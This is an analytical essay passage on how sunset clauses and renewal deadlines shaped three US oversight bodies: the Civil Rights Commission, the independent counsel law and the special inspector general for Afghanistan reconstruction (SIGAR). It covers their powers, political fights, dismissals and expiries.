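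Kennedy rejected the proposed funding cutoff within three days. In his *Remarks and Question and Answer Period* (1963) before newspaper editors on April 19, he said that he had no general power to cut off aid and that giving a president such power would probably be unwise, since a president might use it on another state that displeased him. In a letter to the commission's chairman, John Hannah, he added that a cutoff would hurt the hundreds of thousands of Black Mississippians who received Social Security, school lunches and other benefits. At *The President's News Conference* (1963) on April 24, he again refused what he called a "blanket withdrawal" of federal spending.

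Erwin Griswold, a commissioner and the dean of Harvard Law School, defended the report. In The Harvard Crimson's *Dean Griswold Defends Report Urging Cut*, he said the commission wanted to prevent more grants like the one for the Jackson airport, not to cut off "every nickel" and leave widows and children without support. That is a fair reading of the third request, which referred to funds for the state rather than payments to individuals, but the wording was loose enough for the president to attack the broadest interpretation.

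### From the report to Title VI

Two months later, Kennedy asked Congress for a narrower rule. His *Special Message to the Congress on Civil Rights and Job Opportunities* (1963) proposed a single provision stating that no federal law required the government to fund a programme in which racial discrimination occurred. He said it would not let officials cut off all aid to punish an area. The proposal became Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

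Kennedy's version of the bill clarified that officials could withhold money, and Congress made it stronger. *The Civil Rights Act of 1964* (Downing, 1965), a legislative history for Congress, traces the changes. A House subcommittee added a duty for agencies to eliminate discrimination in the programmes they funded, express authority to cut off assistance, and a right to challenge a cutoff in court. The full Judiciary Committee then exempted programmes that involved only federal insurance or guarantees. Under the final Act, an agency must hold a hearing, make a formal finding, report to Congress and wait 30 days before it ends funding. The cutoff applies only to the programme where the agency found discrimination.

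The commission clearly influenced Title VI, and not only through the Mississippi report. Downing notes that the commission had already recommended this approach for certain programmes. William Taylor, a lawyer at the commission, describes another way the commission shaped the law in *Title VI* (Taylor, 2010), an excerpt from his memoirs. In the autumn of 1963, aides to Senators Hubert Humphrey and Jacob Javits asked him to help draft letters asking every federal agency about discrimination in its grant programmes. The White House then asked Taylor to write the administration's answers to his own questions. He compiled evidence of segregated hospitals, schools and training programmes that received federal money, and the senators used it to argue for Title VI. Many officials told him they lacked the authority to withhold funds. Taylor disagreed, but their position strengthened the case for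 a new law.

Taylor was a participant writing decades later, and he had good reason to remember his part as important. The idea also had other sources. Representative Adam Clayton Powell had tried for years to attach similar conditions to spending bills, and Southern School News reported that the Mississippi report apparently set off a new wave of these amendments. Kennedy's June message repeatedly mentioned Birmingham, Alabama, where police had attacked civil rights demonstrators in May. The demonstrations probably did more than the commission to produce a bill. The commission contributed a public demand to tie federal money to compliance, and a lawyer who knew the grant programmes well enough to show why that mattered.

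The law had large effects once schools began to depend on federal money. A decade after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling, about 2% of Black children in the old South attended school with white children. By the end of the 1960s, more than half of Black children were in desegregated public schools, according to Taylor, who credits Title VI and Justice Department lawsuits.

### The extensions

The Mississippi report came out less than six months before the commission's final report was due. Southern senators, led by James Eastland and John Stennis of Mississippi, indicated they would fight the commission's next extension. The commission had angered them and embarrassed President Kennedy, giving both a reason to let it expire, but Kennedy still asked for four more years. In October 1963, the Senate attached a one-year extension to an unrelated private bill by 71 votes to 15, and the House agreed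 by 265 to 80. The House Judiciary Committee then voted to make the commission permanent, but the 1964 Act extended it only to January 1968.

| Year of law | Term due to end | How Congress acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1959 | Civil Rights Act creates the commission |
| 1959 | 1961 | Rider to a spending bill |
| 1961 | 1963 | Rider to a spending bill |
| 1963 | 1964 | Rider to a private bill |
| 1964 | 1968 | Civil Rights Act |
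| 1967 | 1973 | Separate extension |
| 1972 | 1978 | Separate extension |
| 1978 | 1983 | Separate extension |
| 1983 | 1989 | New commission replaces the old one |
| 1989 | 1991 | Separate extension |
| 1991 | 1994 | Separate extension |
| 1994 | 1996 | Separate extension |

Until 1983, the end dates in the table are deadlines for the commission's final report, after which it had 60 days to close. The commission won seven extensions in a row between 1959 and 1978. A body with a 90% chance at each renewal would have had about a 48% chance of winning all seven. The first three extensions were riders on other bills, so supporters did not have to pass a separate civil rights bill against Southern opposition.

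### The dismissals of 1983

The 1957 Act did not explicitly require a president to have a reason for removing a commissioner. In 1981, President Reagan replaced the chairman, Arthur Flemming, and another member, Stephen Horn. Time's *A setback for civil rights?* reported that Flemming had been attacking the administration's record on civil rights. In May 1983, Reagan announced that he would dismiss three more critics. One of them, Rabbi Murray Saltzman, said he had heard about it only from reporters, according to Mirga's *Administration Plans To Replace Three Civil-Rights Commissioners* (1983).

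Reagan's nominees needed Senate confirmation, and the commission needed a new law by the autumn. The two disputes merged when senators who opposed the nominees supported a renewal bill that would keep the existing members in their seats. The White House wanted to replace those members with its nominees. It said Reagan had accepted several compromises and his opponents had rejected each one. The authorization expired on September 30 with no agreement, and the 60-day closing period began.

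In late October, the Senate Judiciary Committee was ready to approve a compromise that would have added two seats for Reagan's nominees but left his critics in the majority. Reagan fired the three commissioners that morning, and the committee's chairman cancelled the session. Education Week (1983) reported that the dismissals left the commission without its quorum of four as it was about to release its annual review of the federal civil rights budget. Two of those dismissed, Mary Frances Berry and Blandina Ramirez, sued, and in November a federal judge temporarily barred their removal.

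Congress and the White House then agreed to replace the commission instead of extending it. The old body expired after releasing one last critical report, and the new one began about 18 hours later, when Reagan signed the bill on November 30. The U.S. Congress' *United States Commission on Civil Rights Act of 1983* (1983) gives the commission eight members, no more than four from one party. The president appoints four and congressional leaders appoint the other four, without Senate confirmation. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil Rights Commission* (2020), a president can remove a member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and five members make a quorum.

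The new rules gave the commission legal independence from the president and protected commissioners once they were in office, but did not guarantee that the old majority would return. Education Week reported that people expected most of the old members to be reappointed. Berry and Ramirez returned, but Reagan and House Republican leaders left out two moderate Republicans. The new majority was closer to Reagan's views than the old one and shared much of his opposition to racial quotas.

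Critics of the new majority then turned to the budget. In 1986, halfway through the commission's six-year term, the House acted to cut off its funding at the end of the year. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Abolish the U.S. Civil Rights Commission* welcomed this, even though the conservative think tank thought the commission had performed well under its Reagan-appointed chairman. The paper also called for Congress to repeal the statute, because a later liberal president could otherwise revive the commission and fill it with liberals. Congress ultimately kept the commission open with a much smaller budget.

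### Thirty years past the expiry date

The statute's termination clause, *42 U.S.C. § 1975d* (2021), reads in full: "This chapter shall terminate on September 30, 1996." Congress has not extended that date, but the commission still operates because Congress keeps appropriating money for it. House committee reports accompanied renewal bills in 1996 and 1998, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Legislative History of the United States Civil Rights Commission* (2005), but neither bill became law.

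The legal argument for the commission's survival is that an appropriation is also an act of Congress, so a later law that gives the commission money by name suggests that Congress wants it to continue despite the earlier expiration date. This argument is adequate for paying salaries and publishing reports. It is less secure for subpoenas, because a company or official could argue that the chapter granting the power had expired and that a line in a spending bill did not revive it. Even if the commission won, it might spend a year or more in court, as it did in Louisiana.

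The commission also lost its scheduled review. Government Accountability Office auditors told Congress in 1997 that the commission was in disarray and had limited awareness of how it was using its resources. They called for more financial oversight in 2003, and for stronger quality checks on its reports and better use of its state advisory committees in 2006. In Texas, findings like these would go into a bill that the legislature had to pass to keep the agency open. Congress, by contrast, could fund the commission for another year without deciding whether to fix these problems.

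An edition of the U.S. Code current through Public Law 119-102, from the 2025–2026 Congress, still gives the 1996 termination date. The shutdown that began in October 2025, when Congress was late with its annual spending bills, affected both standing bodies and those past their termination dates.

### Productive or easy to capture

The commission did much of its most influential work during terms of two years or less. Its 1959 report recommended temporary federal voting registrars, which Congress adopted in a different form in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The requirement to submit a final report gave the commission a reason to finish investigations quickly. But no deadline required the Mississippi report, and the commission remained outspoken after its terms grew longer. In 1970, with more than two years left in its term, it published a sharply critical review of how federal agencies under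 President Nixon enforced civil rights law. Its early influence probably owed more to the civil rights movement and to growing majorities in Congress than to the length of its term.

The evidence that short authorizations made the commission easy to capture is also weaker than the 1983 crisis suggests. Nixon forced out the chairman, Theodore Hesburgh, in November 1972, a month after Congress had renewed the commission until 1978. Reagan removed Flemming and Horn almost two years before the next expiry. Presidents could do this at any time because the law did not protect commissioners from dismissal, so a permanent commission under the same law would have been just as exposed.

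The 1983 deadline meant the commission would close if neither Reagan nor Congress gave way. Reagan therefore had some reason to sign a renewal bill, and Congress could use that bill to protect commissioners from removal. Without the deadline, Congress would have needed a separate law to protect them, which Reagan could have vetoed with few consequences. The deadline helped Reagan change the commission's majority, but it also helped Congress end his power to fire members at will.

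The commission's membership changed again in 2004, eight years after its statute had expired. Two commissioners who had been Republicans when appointed re-registered as independents, and President George W. Bush filled vacancies with two more Republicans. Democracy Now!'s *Bush Maneuvers to Stack Commission on Civil Rights with Conservatives* (2007) reported critics' view that this had in effect given the party six of the eight seats. The limit of four members from one party applies only to formal affiliation. A scheduled renewal would have given Congress an opportunity to close that loophole, but Congress last renewed the commission through the *Civil Rights Commission Amendments Act of 1994* (1994).

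## The independent counsel law

Congress last renewed the Civil Rights Commission in 1994, the same year it revived a law that created far more powerful investigators. The law had judges appoint an outside prosecutor, called an independent counsel, to investigate the president or other senior officials. The counsel could compel testimony and documents through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. The counsel had no say over other agencies' funds. The law expired every five years unless Congress renewed it, and in 1999 Congress let it expire for good.

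### How the law worked

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The Attorney General and his deputy resigned rather than fire Cox, but the next official in line did it. Priester, Rozelle and Horowitz (1999), in *The Independent Counsel Statute*, recount that Congress stopped work on a law once it saw that Cox's successor was independent and doing his job well. By 1978, however, Congress had concluded that voluntary appointments would not restore public trust. It wrote a mandatory procedure into the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, and Maskell (1998), in *Independent Counsel Provisions*, sets out how it came to work:

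1. The Attorney General received an allegation that a covered official had broken federal criminal law. The list covered the president, vice president, cabinet members and other senior officials. The Attorney General had 30 days to decide whether the allegation was specific and came from a credible source.
2. If it did, the Attorney General had 90 days for a preliminary investigation, and could ask for 60 more. The Attorney General could not issue subpoenas, convene a grand jury or offer anyone immunity at this stage.
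3. If there were "reasonable grounds to believe that further investigation is warranted", the Attorney General had to apply to a panel of three federal judges, whom the Chief Justice appointed for two-year terms. No court could review the decision on whether to apply.
4. The judges chose the counsel and defined what he or she could investigate.
5. The counsel then had the Justice Department's full powers to investigate and prosecute, and could challenge claims of executive privilege in court. Only the Attorney General could remove a counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity.

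An independent counsel could ask a judge directly to enforce a subpoena, while the Civil Rights Commission had to ask the Attorney General to enforce its subpoenas. From 1987, a permanent appropriation paid "all necessary expenses" of the independent counsels' investigations. Congress's auditors reviewed the spending every six months but could not cap it.

The five-year sunset applied only to the appointment of new counsels. Existing counsels could finish their investigations, so nobody could end an investigation by waiting for the law to expire. The judges appointed one counsel, Joseph diGenova, on December 14, 1992, the day before the law lapsed, and he filed his final report almost three years later. Another, David Barrett, filed his in August 2004, more than five years after the final expiry.

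### *Morrison v. Olson*

The Supreme Court case that tested the law began with a dispute over documents that the Environmental Protection Agency had withheld from the House of Representatives. The judges appointed Alexia Morrison to investigate whether Theodore Olson, a former assistant attorney general, had lied to Congress about the dispute. When Morrison's grand jury subpoenaed him, Olson asked the courts to cancel the subpoena, arguing that her office was unconstitutional. A federal appeals court agreed with him in January 1988, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to one in June in *Morrison, Independent Counsel v. Olson et al* (1988).

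The Constitution requires the president to nominate principal officers, but lets Congress give courts the power to appoint "inferior" ones. Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that an independent counsel was an inferior officer because the Attorney General could remove her and her duties, jurisdiction and tenure were limited. He also held that requiring good cause for removal did not take away too much of the president's power, since only the Attorney General could start the process of appointing a counsel. Congress had kept no control over the counsel except through impeachment. Rehnquist read the judges' powers narrowly, so that they could not end a counsel's office while her investigation was still under way.

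Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone, arguing that the Constitution gives the president "all of the executive power" (National Constitution Center, *Morrison v. Olson*) and that prosecution is plainly part of it. He also made a practical argument that later critics of the law often repeated. An ordinary prosecutor with many cases and a limited budget has to decide which offences matter most, while a counsel with one target and unlimited money does not, and voters cannot hold anyone responsible if the counsel goes too far.

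Later Supreme Court rulings on the removal of officials have narrowed the precedent, but at the time it left Congress to decide the law's future. Morrison found too little evidence to charge Olson and closed the case in March 1989, nearly three years after it began.

### Four deadlines and a change of sides

| Date | What happened to the law | Investigations that shaped the debate |
|---|---|---|
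| October 26, 1978 | Enacted for five years | Watergate |
| January 3, 1983 | Renewed | Alleged cocaine use by two aides to President Carter |
| December 15, 1987 | Renewed | Several Reagan officials |
| December 15, 1992 | Lapsed | Iran-Contra |
| June 30, 1994 | Revived | Whitewater |
| June 30, 1999 | Expired | President Clinton |

Congress used the first two renewals to fix problems. In the early 1980s, President Reagan's Justice Department told Congress that it could handle nearly all such cases itself. Congress renewed the law anyway. But because prosecutors would not normally have pursued the cocaine allegations, it told the Attorney General to consider the department's usual charging policies. By 1987 a Senate committee had found that the Attorney General was misusing this provision to close cases too early, so Congress tightened the wording. Reagan signed the renewal despite doubts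 about whether the law was constitutional. At the time, one independent counsel was investigating his Attorney General, and another, Lawrence Walsh, was investigating the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had sold arms to Iran and allegedly diverted the profits to rebels in Nicaragua.

Walsh was still investigating when the law came up for renewal in 1992. The Senate Republican leader, Dole (1992), in *Welcome News From Lawrence Walsh*, called the investigation a "$32 million Iran-Contra extravaganza". Bush (1992), in *Statement of Administration Policy*, threatened a veto, objecting that independent counsels were practically unaccountable and that the bill treated members of Congress more gently than executive officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reno Urges Lawmakers to Renew Special Prosecutors Measure*, 28 Republican senators threatened a filibuster. That was fewer than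 the 41 needed to block a vote indefinitely, but the session was nearly over and Congress adjourned without renewing the law. Congress had already adjourned when Walsh brought a new indictment against former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger just before the November election, so Republican fury over the indictment cannot explain the lapse.

Bill Clinton won that election, and the parties began to switch positions on the law. His Attorney General, Janet Reno, asked Congress in 1993 to bring it back. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that by November some Republicans were demanding an independent counsel to investigate Clinton's commerce secretary. When the Whitewater controversy over the Clintons' land dealings in Arkansas followed, Reno at first refused to name a special counsel herself, arguing that people who didn't trust her to investigate wouldn't trust her to choose the investigator.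 She gave way in January 1994 and appointed Robert Fiske, a Republican.

Clinton signed the revived law on June 30, 1994, and called it "a foundation stone" of public trust. He denied that it had been a tool for attacking Republican presidents or a waste of money. Reno asked the judges to keep Fiske, but in August they replaced him with Kenneth Starr because the law was meant to take the choice away from the Attorney General. Starr later investigated Clinton's statements about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a White House aide, and sent the House the report that led to Clinton's impeachment in 1998.

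By 1999, the law had few defenders in either party. Senators Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, and Mitch McConnell, a Republican, held a joint news conference to call for its end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Independent Counsel Law Faces Reform--Or Demise*. Reno now opposed renewal, as did Starr. Public Citizen (1999), a watchdog group that had taken part in the debate over the original law, wanted major changes or no renewal. Samuel Dash, former chief counsel of the Senate Watergate committee, still supported the law. In testimony to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, he quoted Reno's 1993 statement that the Iran-Contra investigation proved the law was necessary, and said she had been right then.

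### Cost, scope and accountability

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held five days of hearings between February and April 1999. The chairman, Fred Thompson, said at the opening that some of Starr's harshest critics had not objected to Walsh's long and expensive investigation of a Republican administration (*The Future of the Independent Counsel Act*, 1999).

*Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* (Maskell and Sullivan, 2006) gives the total cost of all 20 investigations to September 2005 as $228.7 million, based mainly on audits by the Government Accountability Office.

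| Investigation | Counsels | Cost | Outcome for the main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitewater, Lewinsky and related matters | Starr, Ray, Thomas | $73.6 million | No charges against either Clinton |
| Iran-Contra | Walsh | $47.9 million | Oliver North's convictions overturned or dropped |
| Housing department grants | Adams, Thompson | $29.4 million | No charges against Secretary Samuel Pierce |
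| Gifts to the agriculture secretary | Smaltz | $25.2 million | Mike Espy acquitted on all counts |
| False statements by the housing secretary | Barrett | $24.4 million | Henry Cisneros admitted a misdemeanour |

These five investigations account for about 88% of the total. The other 15 cost an average of $1.9 million each, and one cost $3,300. Congress had tried to control costs in 1994 with rules on pay, travel and office space, yet three of the five most expensive investigations began within the next eleven months. The rules limited particular expenses but not how long a counsel could work or how many leads he could follow.

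Twelve of the 20 investigations ended without charging anyone. Only two led to a lasting conviction or guilty plea for the main subject, and President Clinton later pardoned one of those subjects, Cisneros. These counts understate what the law achieved. The housing investigation alone led to 11 guilty pleas and the conviction of several former officials, and a credible finding that an official had done nothing criminal was also useful. Starr acknowledged in *Statement of Kenneth Starr* (1999) that the law probably deterred some crime and reassured the public when a counsel closed a case without charges.

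Critics also complained that counsels could extend their investigations too easily. A counsel could pursue "related" matters, and Attorney General Reno and the judges expanded Starr's jurisdiction four times. Starr replied that Reno had found a conflict of interest each time, so the alternative was to start another office from scratch. He also said the limits on his jurisdiction slowed him down. Arkansas governor Jim Guy Tucker spent 16 months arguing that his indictment fell outside Starr's authority, lost, and eventually pleaded guilty. Starr opposed a time limit on each investigation because he expected defence lawyers to stall until it expired.

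Witnesses disagreed about what was wrong with the law. Many critics thought counsels had too much independence. Starr thought they had less than the law promised, because the Justice Department could withhold help and no court would enforce the Attorney General's duty to seek a counsel. He also thought a president's allies could attack a counsel whom no one in government had a reason to defend. If the critics were right, Congress needed to impose more supervision. Starr concluded that the counsels' independence could not be secured this way and recommended returning these cases to the Justice Department.

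### The special counsel regulations

Nine days after the law expired, the Justice Department issued regulations for "special counsels". The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002) compares the two systems in detail.

| | Independent counsel | Special counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of counsel | Three judges | Attorney General |
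| Jurisdiction | Judges define it | Attorney General defines it |
| Major decisions | Counsel decides | Attorney General can overrule |
| Removal | Good cause or incapacity | Good cause, including breach of department policy |
| Budget | Open-ended | Attorney General approves it |
| Final report | To the judges, who can publish it | Confidential, to the Attorney General |

The Attorney General must give a special counsel's views "substantial deference". If the Attorney General overrules a decision, Congress must be told, but only after the investigation ends. The Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, also decides each year whether the investigation should continue. The department introduced this yearly review of each case to replace the independent counsel system, which Congress had let expire on a fixed date.

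A special counsel has much the same power to compel evidence as an independent counsel had, but an official who answers to the president now supervises its use. The Attorney General also controls what the public learns when the investigation ends. When Robert Mueller finished investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, Attorney General William Barr published his own summary of the conclusions more than three weeks before he released a redacted version of the report. Barr had also been Attorney General in 1992, when he criticised the independent counsel law for its lack of accountability.

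Special counsels also lack a statute of their own. In July 2024, a federal judge in Florida dismissed the classified documents charges against Donald Trump, ruling that no law authorised the appointment of the special counsel who brought the case. Other courts had upheld similar appointments, but defendants would find this argument much harder to make if Congress had kept the independent counsel law.

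### Evidence or the latest scandal

On a favourable reading, the sunset worked as intended. Starr called the law "a worthwhile experiment" that had produced clear results. By 1999, Congress had 20 investigations to consider. The Senate committee heard from former counsels, the judges who appointed them and, for the first time at a renewal, people the counsels had investigated. Opponents came from both parties, and some, including Reno, had changed their minds after using the law. This fits Gersen's argument that legislators can learn from a temporary law before they renew it.

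The earlier deadlines fit that reading less well. Republicans had already made most of the 1999 complaints in 1992, and Scalia had made the central one in 1988. Congress revived the law in 1994 without solving the problem of a prosecutor with one case and no budget limit, largely because a Democratic president was now under suspicion. Some politicians were consistent, including Republican senator William Cohen, who still co-sponsored the bill after Iran-Contra, but most positions depended on which party's president was under investigation. By 1999, both parties had been investigated under the law, and there were, as Thompson put it, "gored oxen on both sides". Congress did judge the law on experience, but enough members were willing to apply the lesson to their own party's investigations only after each side had been through a scandal.

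The expiry date then made it easy to act on that judgement. Senators had many competing plans for reform, and some Republicans worried that ending the law would leave sensitive cases with Reno. If the law had been permanent, these disagreements would probably have kept it in force. Automatic expiry had worked less well in 1992, when it allowed a minority of senators and a president whose own officials were under investigation to end the law against the wishes of the majority party. That lapse lasted 18 months and led to a change of prosecutor midway through the Whitewater case.

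Former senator Howard Baker suggested letting the law expire, watching how the Justice Department managed without it, and reconsidering once tempers had cooled. Starr endorsed the idea. Congress let the law expire but set no date for reconsidering it. In 2003, senators introduced a bill for a new independent counsel law (Congressional Record, 2003), but it failed. The sunset clause had forced Congress to review the law every five years, but after 1999 no deadline required Congress to review the special counsel system.

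## The special inspector general for Afghanistan

The independent counsel law expired on fixed dates. In January 2008, Congress instead required the office of the special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) to close once agencies had spent nearly all the money SIGAR audited. SIGAR could demand records from any federal agency and subpoena documents from companies. It could recommend that an agency stop, reduce or recover a payment, but the agency made the decision. In December 2024, Congress replaced the spending condition with a fixed date, and SIGAR closed on January 31, 2026.

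### One programme across several departments

By 2008, the United States had been paying to rebuild Afghanistan for six years. The Pentagon trained and equipped the army, the State Department funded police and anti-drug programmes, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main foreign aid agency, built roads, power lines and clinics. Each had its own inspector general, who could not follow a project into another department. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) gives the example of Afghanistan's courts, which State, USAID, the Pentagon and the Justice Department worked on, sometimes jointly. Reconstruction money eventually passed through 44 accounts.

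The founding statute, in the version SIGAR published with amendments up to June 2009, placed the inspector general under the general supervision of the secretaries of state and defence. But it barred officials in their departments and in USAID from blocking an audit, investigation or subpoena. The president chose the inspector general without a Senate vote. Federal agencies had to supply information on request "insofar as is practicable" and lawful. As with other inspectors general, his only remedy for an unreasonable refusal was to report it, in his case "without delay" to the responsible secretary and six congressional committees.

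President Bush had 30 days to appoint an inspector general, but the first, retired Marine general Arnold Fields, did not take office until July. Fields resigned in early 2011, after other inspectors general found serious weaknesses in his office and senators called for his removal. John Sopko, a former prosecutor and congressional investigator, took over in 2012 and stayed for more than twelve years.

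SIGAR's powers were weaker in Afghanistan itself. The United States hired Afghan contractors to create jobs, and SIGAR struggled to get records from these firms or compel them to cooperate. Many Afghans moved money through informal brokers who kept handwritten ledgers. Afghan bank records were often incomplete, and American courts generally could not accept them. In 2018, however, prosecutors used certified Afghan bank records to convict a dual US-Afghan citizen of fraud over a $15.8 million government loan for a marble mine.

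The ban on blocking investigations did not cover everyone SIGAR relied on. In 2013, according to SIGAR, the deputy US ambassador in Kabul told a Justice Department official working with SIGAR's investigators to stop looking into the Afghan president's brother and the first vice president. SIGAR connects both men to a fraud of nearly $1 billion that almost caused Afghanistan's largest bank to collapse. Like the Civil Rights Commission in Mississippi, SIGAR was legally independent but needed help from officials with other priorities.

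### From a threshold to a date

The SIGAR statute ended the office 180 days after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million. This removed the usual incentive to delay, because an agency that spent its Afghan money slowly would have kept SIGAR open longer.

The weakness of this trigger was that it depended on knowing how much money remained. Between 2005 and 2022, the Pentagon moved $47.5 billion from its fund for Afghan forces into a trust fund for foreign military sales. It recorded all the money as spent, although some had only moved to the trust fund. The Pentagon's own inspector general criticised the practice in 2023, but two years later the department had still not corrected the figures. SIGAR estimated that the Pentagon had overstated its spending by at least $2.9 billion and possibly $9.1 billion. That is roughly 12 to 36 times the $250 million threshold, so it would have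 been hard to tell when the 180 days should begin.

New spending also postponed SIGAR's termination. From October 2021 to June 2025, the United States appropriated nearly $3.5 billion more for Afghanistan, mostly for humanitarian aid. Under its original sunset clause, SIGAR might have lasted as long as Congress kept funding that aid.

SIGAR posted a plan for its own closure in June 2024. On December 23, President Biden signed the defence act for fiscal 2025, and section 7809 set the closing date at January 31, 2026, about 13 months away. SIGAR (2024) posted a notice of its sunset the same day. The new date turned out to be close to the end of the spending as well, because the Trump administration terminated all aid awards inside Afghanistan in 2025.

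### What SIGAR found and what it saved

Congress had appropriated $148.2 billion for Afghan reconstruction by June 2025. SIGAR counted 1,327 instances of waste, fraud and abuse in 793 reports and 659 closed investigations, worth between $26.0 billion and $29.2 billion. About 1,160 of these were waste, which SIGAR, following the Government Accountability Office, defined as spending resources "carelessly, extravagantly, or to no purpose". Waste need not be illegal. Fraud made up only $594 million of the total.

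Two programmes account for nearly half of the lower figure. SIGAR counted all $7.3 billion spent on fighting the drug trade, because Afghanistan was still the world's largest opium supplier afterwards, and $4.7 billion spent on trying to govern areas that soldiers had cleared of insurgents. In both cases SIGAR judged that a policy had failed, and a defender of either programme could argue that it achieved something. Other cases are harder to dispute. The Pentagon paid $486 million for 20 transport planes that barely flew, and 16 of them were later sold as scrap for a total of $32,000. The true total could also be higher than SIGAR's, since its auditors did not examine every project.

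SIGAR put the savings from its work at $4.6 billion. About $2.5 billion came from audits, mostly from planned spending that agencies cancelled or reduced. The other $2.1 billion came from investigations, including more than $400 million in penalties still pending in one case. Some of the audit savings are projections. When the Pentagon estimated that one recommendation saved $5.5 million a year in maintenance, SIGAR extended the saving to the end of the contract and counted more than $16.5 million.

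Accounting firms working for SIGAR audited about $10.2 billion of contracts and grants and questioned $541 million of the costs. Agencies agreed to recover $35 million, less than 7% of the questioned amount. They allowed some costs because the contractor later found the missing paperwork, and others because the agency had approved them in advance or decided that they complied with the contract. The agencies made these decisions, and a contractor could appeal one without SIGAR knowing.

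SIGAR's investigations led to 171 criminal convictions. In one case, seven American service members and a civilian contractor went to prison after taking bribes from an Afghan trucking company that was stealing fuel meant for a US base. SIGAR also referred 1,076 people and companies to agencies that could bar them from government contracts. The agencies suspended 141 and barred 582, which stopped future payments to bad contractors, but SIGAR again needed an agency's agreement each time.

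By June 2025, the government had committed $789 million to SIGAR and the Afghan work of the State and USAID inspectors general combined, so SIGAR alone cost less. SIGAR claims savings of nearly six times the $789 million. Even if agencies would have made half of those savings without it, SIGAR would have covered its costs, though much of the "saved" money probably went to other military spending.

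### Two attempts to stop aircraft purchases

In June 2013, SIGAR examined a $772 million plan to buy 48 aircraft for an Afghan special forces wing that flew missions against drug traffickers and terrorists. The wing did not have enough people to fly and maintain the new fleet, and the Afghan government had not fully backed the plan. SIGAR urged the Pentagon to suspend the contracts until the Afghan ministries agreed on who would run the wing. The Pentagon replied that it had already awarded the contracts and would complete the purchase.

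SIGAR could do nothing further except tell Congress and the public. Its prediction that the fleet would go unused was too pessimistic, since the wing became one of the more capable Afghan units, although it relied heavily on American contractors for maintenance. A binding hold would have given SIGAR's auditors the final say on a military judgement they may have got partly wrong.

A later warning had more effect. In January 2019, SIGAR reported that the Afghan air force would not be able to operate all 159 Black Hawk helicopters that the Pentagon planned to buy. Buying and supporting them, including training crews, would cost between $5.8 billion and $7.0 billion over seven years. SIGAR recommended only that the Pentagon consider whether it needed that many. In September, the Senate's defence spending subcommittee recommended cutting $463 million from the next year's budget for the helicopters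 and told the Secretary of Defense to suspend purchases for that year. The Pentagon reduced the order to 53.

The 2019 recommendation was milder than the 2013 one, but before the Pentagon had completed the purchases, it reached a committee that controlled the money. Withholding recommendations seem to work mainly in this way. They need good timing and an ally who controls funding, and a watchdog close to its end date has fewer chances to get either.

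### Refusals after the withdrawal

All SIGAR staff left Afghanistan in August 2021, when the government collapsed and the US embassy evacuated. SIGAR then began investigating the collapse and tracking the humanitarian aid that continued. In 2022, Sopko told Congress that the State Department and USAID were refusing to answer questions they had routinely answered before. The State Department and the Pentagon also denied his staff access to officials for a study of why the Afghan army had collapsed.

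State Department lawyers argued that SIGAR's authority covered reconstruction but not humanitarian aid. The statute supports SIGAR's broader reading. Its list of the spending SIGAR had to report on includes contracts to "provide products or services to the people of Afghanistan", and its definition of reconstruction money extends to funds under "any other provision of law". The dispute also affected how long the office would last, because the unspent total would fall below $250 million sooner if humanitarian aid did not count.

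Sopko reported the refusals to Congress, as the statute required, but the president's party controlled Congress and did little about them. Republicans won the House that November and took up his complaints, and the agencies gradually resumed some cooperation. Sopko testified in April 2023 that he could not assure taxpayers that their money was not funding the Taliban. A year later, SIGAR reported that groups delivering US-funded aid had paid at least $10.9 million in taxes to the Taliban government, and that the agencies had not known about millions of dollars of these payments.

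The refusals of 2025 concerned older spending. The Pentagon did not answer repeated questions about the billions it might have misreported. Despite repeated requests, it had also never told SIGAR how much it spent on its own personnel to train and advise Afghan forces. SIGAR acknowledges that the Pentagon may be unable to correct its accounts, because it lost track of the money after passing it to six military branches and offices. In that case, compelling the Pentagon to hand over records would not recover the missing information. When USAID was dismantled in 2025, SIGAR also lost access to many of the officials who knew the agency's aid programmes.

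### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Sopko and the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the State Department. In February, he dismissed the USAID inspector general, whose office had warned a day earlier that the freeze on foreign aid was putting hundreds of millions of dollars of food at risk of spoiling.

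The president could remove SIGAR's head on the same terms as other inspectors general. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. He dismissed inspectors general without giving either, and eight of them sued. In September 2025, a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

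Neither SIGAR's sunset nor the permanent status of the other offices protected them from this. Sopko's deputy, Gene Aloise, became acting inspector general, and under him SIGAR still accused the Pentagon in its final report of preventing accurate reporting to Congress. SIGAR also harshly criticized the whole war, which both parties had managed at different times. It is impossible to know what Sopko would have added.

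### Whether the end date weakened SIGAR

The worst refusals came in 2022, more than two years before Congress set a fixed date for SIGAR to close. The approaching threshold may have encouraged them, but a simpler explanation is that the withdrawal had embarrassed the administration and SIGAR was asking about it.

The fixed date probably mattered more for recommendations. When SIGAR checked in 2020, 80% of the Pentagon's open recommendations were more than a year old, and the average one had been open for 20 months. SIGAR had only 13 months left after the 2024 law, so even at its usual pace, the Pentagon could still have recommendations open when SIGAR closed.

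Criminal suspects had less to gain by waiting for SIGAR to close. Douglas Edelman, a former defence contractor, half owned two companies that had received more than $7 billion in Pentagon contracts to supply jet fuel. SIGAR and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been investigating him since 2018 for evading taxes on income from those contracts. Spanish police arrested him in July 2024, and he pleaded guilty in May 2025, eight months before SIGAR closed. The IRS and the Justice Department could continue the case after that. The penalties were still pending when SIGAR wrote its final report, which valued the potential recovery at $418 million.

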